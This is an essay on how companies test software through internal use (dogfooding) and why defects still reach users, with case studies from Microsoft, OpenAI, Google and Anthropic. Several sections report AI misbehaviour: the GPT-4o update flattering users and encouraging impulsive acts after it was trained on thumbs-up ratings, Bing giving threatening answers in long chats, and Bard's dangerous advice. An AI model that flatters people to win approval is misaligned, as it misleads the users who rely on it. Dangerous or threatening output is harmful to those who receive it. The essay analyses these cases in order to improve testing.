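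Some of this testing doesn't need people. Facebook kept racks of phones in a data centre, where computers installed each new version of its apps and measured speed, memory use and battery drain. Such a lab can run the same test on many devices every few hours, which no employee would do, but it can't detect that a feature makes no sense to a new user.

Test rings outside the company add people it could never employ, as Facebook's alpha and beta did for Android. After Buzz launched, its team at Google also decided to test future features on people beyond Google's 20,000 employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google makes more changes to Buzz to address privacy concerns* (2010).

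It still matters who those people are. Google's Trusted Tester programme might well have caught the problem with Buzz, because employees' friends and relatives would have been more likely than employees to try it on a personal account. But Google's staff knew and trusted these testers, and probably few of the testers feared one of their own contacts. Vista's beta had a different weakness, in that many of its users barely used it. People who care about privacy might also avoid betas that collect data on them. ESET found almost no difference in how sensitive beta testers and regular users said they were about privacy, but it could ask only people willing to fill in a questionnaire.

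Testing with an outside ring also means giving up secrecy and exposing volunteers to any defects the staff have missed. Horowitz told Boulton that something like Buzz should be built in dialogue with users rather than under wraps. He had a point, since no closed trial can fully reproduce a public social network. But Google could have begun that dialogue with a few thousand people who had agreed to take part and knew that their contacts might become visible, instead of enrolling tens of millions.

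Companies can already choose which users get a release next, as well as how many. Facebook's Gatekeeper switches could turn on a feature for a particular country, language or phone model. A company whose employees all use new iPhones in California could therefore release next to owners of old Android phones in India, instead of to a random 1 per cent of customers that might include very few of them.

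## Why defects that employees notice still reach customers

Choosing better testers helps only if the company acts on what they find. In the earlier example, some employees were almost certain to encounter the defect, but it had only a 0.18 chance of being fixed before release. That figure was based on illustrative rates of noticing, reporting and fixing. Researchers have measured a few of these rates in practice, and some well-documented launches show where warnings were lost.

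### From noticing to reporting

Suppose the email program sometimes files a message in the wrong folder. An employee who finds it with a search can drag it back in a second, but writing a useful report might take ten minutes. After the third time, searching every folder becomes a habit, and the failure no longer seems worth mentioning. A colleague with the same trouble may assume that somebody has already reported it. Companies have published very little about how often staff work around faults, but some research has examined people's tendency to leave reporting to others.

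Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) argued in *The voice bystander effect* that people are less willing to raise a problem with managers when their colleagues also know about it. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), the researchers surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. The effect appeared in all three studies. It remained after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would do any good, so fear and resignation don't fully explain it. Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where colleagues got on well with their managers, since any of them could then easily report the problem.

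These studies were about workplace problems in general, not software. If the effect carries over, it weakens dogfooding on the defects it should be best at catching, those that many people encounter. Suppose an employee who thinks nobody else has seen a defect has a 50% chance of reporting it. If ten employees notice it and each still has that chance, at least one report is almost certain. But if each has only a 5% chance of reporting it because they leave it to the others, the chance of any report is 40%, lower than for one person alone. Real reporting rates may not fall that far, because the studies measured individuals' willingness to speak, not how often a whole group stayed silent.

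Whether a reported bug gets fixed depends partly on who reported it. *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed* (Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues) studied bug reports for Windows Vista and Windows 7 and surveyed 358 Microsoft employees. Bugs were more likely to get fixed if the reporter had a better reputation, or if the people handling them were on the same team and worked near one another. There may be good reasons for this, since experienced reporters probably write clearer reports and choose more serious bugs. But it is a problem for dogfooding, because an accountant in a foreign office is more likely than a Windows programmer to encounter something the programmers have never seen, and less likely to have a reputation with them.

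### Automatic and human reports

Crashes avoid most of these difficulties because nobody has to describe them. Glerum and colleagues compared automatic and human reports for Windows, Internet Explorer, Microsoft's SQL database and four Office programs. Programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to fix a bug reported automatically through Windows Error Reporting than one reported directly by a person. Their explanation was that an automatic report records the program's internal state when it failed, while a person can describe only the symptoms. An employee who writes "my message vanished" leaves the programmer to work out how to reproduce the problem.

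If those figures compare probabilities, programmers fixed at most 22 per cent of the bugs that people reported, because the repair rate for automatically reported bugs was 4.5 times as high and could not exceed 100 per cent.

The contents of the report are probably only part of the reason. Windows Error Reporting notified programmers only after it had collected enough reports of an unresolved bug, so they knew the bug was common. Crashes and freezes also tend to be more serious than the average complaint, and some human reports are misunderstandings or requests for new features. Attaching better technical data to every human report would help, but it is unlikely to close the whole gap.

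People are less likely to report a silent defect, and programmers are less likely to fix it even once it is reported. In the earlier examples, the chance of at least one report was 0.97 for a crash and 0.36 for an equally common defect that people had to report themselves. If programmers fix 90 per cent of the bugs reported automatically and 20 per cent of the others, which fits the lower of the two measured ratios, the chance of a repair is about 0.88 for the crash and 0.07 for the other defect.

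Programmers can add checks to the code that automatically report some silent defects. If a condition that should always be true is false, the check sends a report and the program keeps running. Windows Error Reporting also accepts reports of these "non-fatal assertion failures". The email program, for example, could check that a moved message has arrived in the folder the user chose. Such checks catch only mistakes that a programmer has thought of, so a company still needs to read what people write.

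### The Windows update that deleted files

In October 2018 Microsoft released a Windows 10 update that deleted some users' files, although outside testers had reported the loss beforehand. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains the cause. Windows lets people move a standard folder such as Documents to another location, like a second drive. The old folder may remain, and it still contains files if the user chose not to move them. Users of the previous update had complained about extra, empty copies of these folders, so Microsoft added code to remove them. Combined with another change to how the update installed itself, that code deleted old folders that still contained files.

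Some users who lost files had never moved a folder themselves. An early version of OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, had an automatic saving feature that redirected the Pictures folder but left existing photos in the old location. The update then deleted those photos.

Microsoft paused the release after two days, when the update had gone only to people who clicked "check for updates". It said users had reported data loss in 1 in 10,000 installations. Windows 10 was running on more than 700 million devices (Microsoft, *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem*, 2018). At the same rate, a full release would have destroyed files on about 70,000 of them.

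Volunteers in the Insider programme noticed this defect, although it was rare enough that a company's staff could easily miss it. According to Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped*, they described it in the Feedback Hub, Microsoft's tool for reporting problems, months before Microsoft finished the update.

Windows Central, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that engineers saw these messages but attributed them to a different problem. For two years, a very small number of testers each month had complained that a new build had deleted their files. Microsoft investigated and found that Windows had signed them into a temporary account with an empty Documents folder, while their files were safe in the usual account. Microsoft added a pop-up message to explain this. When testers whose files really had been deleted sent in the same complaint,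 the engineers assumed that they, too, were in a temporary account.

Neowin's *Microsoft's silence on the Windows 10 1809 delay is deafening* gives the simpler explanation that nobody noticed the report because too few other testers had voted for it. Microsoft's posts don't establish which explanation is right, and each could be true of different reports. In either case, the failure came after testers had encountered the defect.

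Microsoft responded by letting people rate the severity of the problems they report, hoping to spot serious ones "even when feedback volume is low". This would help if Neowin is right, because a single report of lost files could stand out from a hundred complaints about an icon. It would help much less if Windows Central is right, because a tester who has landed in a temporary account also believes that all their files are gone and would also choose the highest rating. Somebody had to ask which account the tester was using, or look for the missing folder, to tell the two cases apart. Windows Central also expected many testers to exaggerate the severity of their problems.

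Release Preview, Microsoft's last ring of volunteer testers, normally received a nearly finished update before the public did. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 10 Insider Preview Build 17763* (2018) records that the ring got that build on 2 October, the day of the public release, so its testers could not give early warning. More testers would have produced more reports, but the same engineers might have read them with the same wrong explanation in mind.

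During its Bug Bashes, which are organized hunts for defects, Microsoft has had employees report problems through the Feedback Hub, as Insiders do. It has aimed to sort these reports within two to three weeks of the end of the event. Facebook, by contrast, automatically turned every employee's report into a task for its engineers. This ensured that someone received each report, but that person could still misread it.

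### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, even though experts whose job was to judge the product had raised doubts. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of honesty. They flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential.

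OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

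The company then tested the new version in several ways. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy, although *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) notes that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Finally, experienced model designers talked to the model at length and judged how it behaved, a step OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model "felt" slightly off.

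This was planned testing by specialists, not dogfooding, but their warning, as is often the case with employees' complaints, didn't include any measurements. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI and its employees give different accounts of how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found the version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. The testers' description was too vague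 if OpenAI is right, but if the employees are right, the warning was reasonably specific and OpenAI gave more weight to a better-looking metric, the number of people who came back to ChatGPT each day.

The user trial was weak evidence in either case. It measured approval through thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. People enjoy flattery, so a flattering model should do well in such a trial. The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and user trials overrule the vibe checks (Willison, 2025, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). He seems right about this launch. Whether testers should usually prevail depends on how often they object to models that turn out to be fine, which OpenAI has not published.

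Users complained immediately. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This did not fully solve the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version dated from late March, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates, including that one, as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but did not trace these cases to the April update, which was in use for only a few days.

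OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, even if testers' judgement was the only evidence and user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations, announce even small updates, and in some cases let volunteers try an alpha version first. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

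Later launches followed at least part of this plan. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the model OpenAI released in August 2025, quotes the company as saying it trained GPT-5 specifically to reduce sycophancy. When OpenAI updated that model in October, it created new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65 to 80 per cent. These are real improvements in testing, but outsiders can't easily check the more important promise, that testers' doubts can stop a launch, because a model held back for that reason may never become public.

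OpenAI still had strong reasons to please users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day. Some people will miss a defect once it is removed, which is another reason not to judge this kind of defect by its popularity.

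### Google's Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, two years before the GPT-4o update, despite much blunter objections from employees. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. Google had asked employees to try Bard shortly before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death.

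In February an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong. Members of Google's responsible innovation group also submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready. The group's head, Jen Gennai, overruled it, according to people familiar with the matter.

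Gennai disputed that account. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. According to her, they decided on a limited, experimental launch with stronger safeguards and suitable disclaimers. Some employees also thought that Google had tested Bard sufficiently and that it was safer than rival chatbots. The article has no figures for how often Bard gave dangerous advice, and the employees' examples come from people who may have been trying to provoke it. The article establishes that the warnings reached people who could have delayed the launch, but not that the launch did serious harm.

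The episode may have discouraged later reports. Employees who worked on ethics told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile. Several saw new rules for internal discussion channels as policing speech, while Google said the rules were meant to reduce toxicity. If staff think managers have already decided, fewer will report the next defect, and managers may wrongly conclude from the drop in reports that the product has improved.

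### Which complaints should stop a release

Managers can reasonably answer that if they stopped for every complaint, they would never release anything. In Microsoft's *Watson*, a 2004 post about the Office team's crash reports, a manager gives another reason for shipping with known bugs: fixing a bug can do more damage than leaving it. A programmer who fixes a toolbar button that sometimes looks wrong may cause crashes on computers with certain video cards. The file deletion in Windows began this way, with a tidy-up that users had asked for. The manager also distrusted anecdotes, since everybody has one. When the team counted crashes instead, it found that a single bug caused 27 per cent of one program's crashes.

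Counting reports works well for crashes, but it would not have helped with the lost files, which were rare, or with the flattery, which users liked. A better rule is to base the amount of evidence a complaint needs on whether the harm can be undone. The company can wait for many reports of a reversible problem, such as a misplaced button. But if one credible person describes irreversible harm, such as deleted files, the company should hold back the change responsible until somebody has reproduced the failure or shown that it did not happen. The company should base this decision on the tester's description of the harm rather than their severity rating, because people exaggerate ratings.

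A company should count a good metric against a complaint only if the metric would have looked worse had the complaint been true. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 model updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that expert testers object to 40 of those 50 but also to 190 of the 950 sound ones. An update they object to then has a 17 per cent chance of being faulty (40 out of 230). If a user trial gives good results for 90 per cent of updates, whether faulty or sound, a good result leaves that chance unchanged. If the trial gives good results for 90 per cent of sound updates but only 30 per cent of faulty ones, a good result lowers the chance to about 7 per cent. OpenAI's trial was closer to the first kind, and its results may even have favoured the faulty version.

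Following these rules would have taken Microsoft little effort in the Windows case. If each report of lost files took an engineer two days to investigate, and 1 in 50 revealed a real defect, Microsoft would have spent 100 days of work on each defect it found. It could also have released the rest of the update on schedule by leaving out the tidy-up code, which would have left users with nothing worse than some empty folders.

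OpenAI had combined its changes into one model, so it could not simply remove the bad change. But it could have kept the old version for another week while testers collected examples of what felt wrong and compared the two versions' answers. Asking for examples is a good way to test a vague complaint, since a tester who can't find any in a week was probably reacting to something minor.

Bard is the hardest case for any such rule, because Google's leaders had heard the objections and accepted the risk. Google already scored its products on readiness for release and required 100 per cent in some categories, such as child safety. In December 2022, after management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, Gennai suggested that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for fairness. A threshold protects customers only if the company sets it before a deadline approaches and doesn't lower it when a competitor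 gets ahead.

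## What AI labs' use of their own products has caught and missed

AI labs use their own models mostly for programming and research, which is very different from the conversations that worried people who tried GPT-4o and Bard before release. Much of this work now goes to agents, models that carry out a task by themselves, editing files and running programs as they go. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work in the company's research organization for every day a person worked. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people did. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

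In January, code for research and infrastructure made up most of this use. Agents have since taken on more of every kind of research work, particularly technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning is still a tiny part of their output. People also often have to intervene. Researchers did so at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

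Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 per cent in March, and worked with people on more than 90 per cent (Soni, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). About 30,000 agents ran on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Claude also writes about 90 per cent of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

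Labs have reasons besides finding defects to use a model early. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, wrote that the model Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while outsiders could not get it, and that it let the company bring some plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). A lab with such an advantage may keep a model in-house for longer, which gives staff more time to run into its faults.

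### What this use leaves out

The labs' staff should be good testers of programming tools, because an agent that gets stuck delays their own work. In a survey by Anthropic, its engineers and researchers said they used Claude most often to fix errors in code and to understand code they had not written. Customers who are professional programmers use it in much the same way.

Other customers want help with homework, a rash or a divorce. Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with Claude into work, education and personal use, and education and personal use can be only a small part of what staff do with the model in office hours. Suppose personal matters make up 20 per cent of customers' conversations but only 0.5 per cent of those in an internal trial. By the calculation Bishop and Povyakalo proposed, the failure rate customers could still face after a trial with no failures is then 40 times as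 high as it would be if the trial had the same mix of conversations as customers' use. Employees surely ask the models about their private lives too, but few would attach those conversations to a bug report.

Like other software companies, an AI lab employs no children and may work in only a few of its customers' languages. Few of its employees write poor instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. An engineer who names the file and the likely cause therefore gets more out of the product than a beginner who types "it's broken, fix it".

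Agents add a lot of use but little variety. If 30,000 of them work on the same company's code with similar instructions, they resemble the 9,000 employees with identical laptops in the earlier example. People also see fewer of the problems when agents do the work. A Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* pointed out that somebody chatting with the model notices a drop in quality and can correct it, whereas in an automated process it may not show until three tasks later. At OpenAI, researchers now post less in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help, apparently because they ask agents instead. That saves time, but an agent that works around a fault may not report it, just as an employee may not.

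### Claude Code in spring 2026

Dogfooding at AI labs ought to work best for programming tools, yet Anthropic's staff failed to stop three changes that made Claude Code worse. Customers complained for about six weeks. On 23 April, Anthropic published an explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | Introduced | Undone or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
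| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits on what Claude writes | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Because the changes affected different users at different times, they looked like one vague decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

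The first change was to reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long Claude thinks before it answers. When Opus 4.6 came to Claude Code in February, the default was high, and for some users the model thought so long that the program looked frozen. Anthropic's tests suggested that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, so it made medium the default. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and on 7 April the company reversed the decision.

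InfoQ partly blames the failure to catch the three changes on staff using different builds from customers. That doesn't explain this change, because Anthropic had measured the loss before release and misjudged how much customers would mind. Its employees may also have minded less than customers did, since people who know about the setting can raise it for a hard problem.

### The bug in idle sessions

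The second change was meant to make returning to an old session faster and cheaper. Claude Code keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation history so that Claude can see on each new turn why it made its earlier edits. To avoid processing a long history again on every turn, Anthropic stores a processed copy, called a cache, and deletes it after a period of inactivity. If a user returns after that, reprocessing the history uses up part of their allowance. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained in a discussion that InfoQ covered that this could be a significant part for a very long conversation.

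Anthropic designed Claude Code to delete old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, to shorten the history, and then go back to keeping everything. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every turn until the session ended. If a programmer asked Claude to fix a calendar that showed meetings on the wrong day, then went to lunch for an hour and a half, Claude would keep losing its reasoning about the calendar after the programmer came back.

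1. When the programmer sends the first message after lunch, Claude Code deletes the morning's reasoning, as Anthropic intended.
2. Claude works out that the fault lies in how the calendar handles time zones, and changes a file.
3. The programmer sends another message. Claude Code keeps only the latest block of reasoning and deletes everything before it, so Claude can see that it changed the file but may not see why.
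4. If the programmer sends a message while Claude is still using a tool, that counts as a new turn, and Claude loses reasoning from the job it is in the middle of.
5. Claude carries on regardless. It may repeat a search it has already done or make an edit that no longer fits its plan.

Each deletion also changed the history, so the stored copy no longer matched and the system had to process the conversation again. Anthropic thinks this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

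The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and dogfooding. Two unrelated experiments had made it hard to reproduce. One changed how servers queued messages, but only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers who tried the customers' build also missed it. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

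Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but they can't be very rare, since anyone who leaves Claude Code open during a long meeting creates one. The defect was also hard to notice, because a programmer whose assistant loses context after a lunch break sees only poor performance, which also happens without any bug.

Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but finding a bug in a change known to be faulty is easier than finding bugs while also avoiding false alarms on hundreds of sound changes.

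### A loss too small to notice

The third change was an addition to the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between uses of its tools and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal testing and released the instruction with the new model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

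No employee could be expected to notice a change of that size. Suppose Claude completed 70 per cent of tasks before the change and 67 per cent after it. A programmer who gave it ten tasks a day would see one extra failure every three or four days. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a company would need about this many tasks with each version:

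(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,750

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the two chosen risks. The 0.03 is the difference in success rates. Because the formula squares it, detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many tasks. Anthropic's agents could easily do 3,750 tasks, but the company would also have to run both versions side by side and know which tasks had failed.

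Some outsiders thought the decline was much larger. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in code quality. His figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 3 per cent, which came from one evaluation of one change, because Kennedy's team tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks in its own work.

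### How Anthropic responded

Customers had been reporting the trouble all along. Nolan writes that Anthropic's executives at first attributed it to deliberate changes they had made to speed up responses and use less of customers' allowances. That explanation was correct for the lower reasoning effort, which probably made it easier to accept for the other problems. Microsoft's engineers similarly had a familiar explanation ready when Windows testers lost their files. Some customers suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had cut quality to save money. The company said it never degrades its models on purpose.

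One customer, Stella Laurenzo, measured the decline and published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool uses. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before editing it to editing first. InfoQ judged that the symptoms she described closely matched the three causes, although Anthropic's account did not confirm everything in her report. Anthropic said that users had made the fixes possible by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples.

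Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build of Claude Code instead of the version it uses to test new features. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the standing instructions and to add soak periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable.

Having employees use the public build is a sound idea, but it would not have been enough to expose the idle-session bug, because the display change hid the bug there too. Suppose 1,000 employees had used the public build, 300 of them had gone back to an idle session, and the display change had hidden the bug in nine out of ten of those sessions. About 30 people would have seen the bug. If one in ten of them had recognized it as a defect, and half of that group had reported it, Anthropic could have expected one or two reports. Employees on the public build also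 aren't trying the features that customers will get next, so a lab needs some staff on the public build and some on the internal one.

### Why chat products are hard to dogfood

A bad chatbot answer comes with no equivalent of the labels that let Microsoft group crashes. The program has worked as designed, the user may not know the answer is wrong, and two people with the same complaint may describe it differently.

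A model can also answer the same question differently each time. If a question produces a dangerous reply 1 time in 20, an engineer who tries it five times after reading an employee's report has a 77 per cent chance of seeing only safe replies. The engineer would need 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a dangerous one. Few people would try that often, so many valid reports must look like mistakes. A report is much more useful if it includes the whole conversation, the model version and the settings, which software can attach automatically.

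Some faults appear only after many turns. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. According to Microsoft (2023), the company had worked with the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4, for months before the model's public release that March. Yet within about a week of the chatbot's launch, Microsoft had to explain why it was misbehaving. The company wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Some answers were threatening. Microsoft also had not fully foreseen that people would use the chatbot for "social entertainment".

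People trying out a search engine probably ask a question or two and close the window. If 1 trial chat in 1,000 reached 15 questions, 5,000 trial chats would include about five that long. The public was curious about the chatbot itself and had many long conversations within days.

Microsoft then limited users to five turns in a chat and 50 a day, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine 'confusion'*. It was also considering ways to let people restart a conversation or adjust its tone (Fortune, 2023). The limit was a crude but sensible stopgap, because Microsoft could not quickly make the model reliable in long chats. It made customers use Bing more in the way Microsoft had expected.

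### Faults that staff found first

Staff have caught some odd behaviour in chat models, especially when it was easy to recognize. In April 2026, employees testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed that it kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the habit developed over several models. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar, and OpenAI investigated. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

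The habit became more obvious in GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional conversation style called Nerdy, which produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. One of the reward signals used in training had given higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. The habit then spread to other styles, probably because OpenAI reused some of the model's own answers in training. OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. After the employees' reports, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to discourage talk of goblins.

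Staff doing ordinary work caught a fault that no evaluation had flagged, but the catch was incomplete. Customers had already encountered the habit in two earlier models, and the repair that staff prompted was to the product they were using, although the fault was in the model. According to Gizmodo, customers encountered the habit again in GPT-5.5. A Google employee found that one of his own agents, which ran GPT-5.5 in a different program, used "goblin" several times a day. That program presumably lacked the instruction OpenAI had written for Codex.

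Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to investigate because anyone can search for the word, whereas no single word identifies the kind of flattery that spoiled the GPT-4o update.

In a more serious case at OpenAI, staff had limited, monitored use of a model trained to work alone for long periods. Their use revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and strengthened its safeguards before letting some staff use the model again (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)).

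Neither case shows how often internal use works, because labs choose which catches to publish and rarely write about defects that engineers fix quickly. Both suggest that staff are best at catching behaviour that is strange or disruptive enough to interrupt their work.

### Simulated users

A company can have a language model play users who don't work there. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a system that does this to test a company's chat assistant. Each simulated user has a role, a level of knowledge, a goal and limited patience. One might be a sceptical beginner who wants to compare two headlines and will give up after four turns. A model writes this user's messages, the assistant replies, and a second model judges whether the user got what they wanted.

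Maiorano calls this dogfooding, but it is planned testing, since nobody relies on the assistant for real work. It can still find faults that checks on single answers miss. One simulated user asked which option had the highest score and then asked the assistant to apply it to a project. The assistant answered the question correctly, then said the user could apply the option in the settings panel. It failed in this way in 3 of the 13 scenarios where the user asked for information and then an action. In a separate test of follow-up questions, the assistant lost track completely in 4 of 15 conversations, none of them longer than four turns.

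In the best full run, simulated users achieved their goals in 77 per cent of 108 scenarios. A run took about 12 minutes and cost $0.17 for the simulated users and the judge, excluding the cost of running the assistant. Having two people assess the same conversations would cost an estimated $1,080.

Maiorano reports that over roughly two weeks of repairs, the share of conversations that passed rose from about 57 to 70 per cent, just enough to meet the release threshold. Much of that rise could be luck. The passing run was the best of nine on the same day, and the worst scored 57 per cent, the same as the first run of the series. If every conversation had a 63 per cent chance of passing, the day's average, the best and worst of nine runs would typically differ by about 14 points. They differed by 13. A team that repeats a test until its product passes learns little from the pass, so it should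 decide beforehand how many runs to do and use the average.

A bigger weakness is that nobody has checked whether the simulated users behave like real ones. The development team wrote the scenarios, so they may leave out problems the team hasn't thought of. At first, the simulated impatient users gave up in 52 per cent of conversations. Maiorano considered this unrealistic and adjusted a setting to correct it. The simulated user, the assistant and the judge all ran on Google's Gemini models, and a judge may miss mistakes that it would make itself. A model told to write like a 12-year-old will produce only an approximation of one, which is better than nothing but doesn't replace watching real 12-year-olds use the product.

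### Automatic release gates

A company can also let test results decide whether a build goes out. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, tried this on an internal marketing assistant, using questions drawn partly from employees' real sessions. The system measured what share of tasks the assistant completed, whether it kept track of earlier research, how slow its slowest answers were, how it handled unsafe requests, and how often it cited evidence when it should. The 15-second limit on response time came from dogfooding, because staff consistently gave up on answers that took longer.

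The gate approved a build that met all five targets and rejected one that fell far short on any of them. For evidence, that meant scoring below 70 per cent of the target. A person decided on anything in between. Over four weeks and 38 runs, the gate approved 36 and rejected two. It would have approved those two as well without the evidence measure. In both, the assistant cited evidence in only 50 per cent of the cases that needed it, against a target of 80 per cent.

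This is weak evidence that the gate works. The only two rejections were in the first two runs of the series and were for the same fault. Maiorano notes that no approved build led to a later rejection, but the approvals and rejections all came from the same gate, so a fault it could not measure would not have led to a rejection. The assistant scored 100 per cent on keeping track of research in every run, so that measure never affected a decision. The assistant had not yet gone to outside customers, whose complaints might have revealed faults the gate missed.

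Gates and simulated users are more promising for catching known faults if they return than for discovering new ones. Once Anthropic knew about the idle-session bug, it could write a test in which a simulated programmer starts a job, leaves for 61 minutes, comes back and asks Claude why it made its last three edits. The test would have to run on the public build, both with and without the display change. It would cost very little to run before every release, but nobody had a reason to write it in March.

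## What internal use can and cannot show about an AI model's safety

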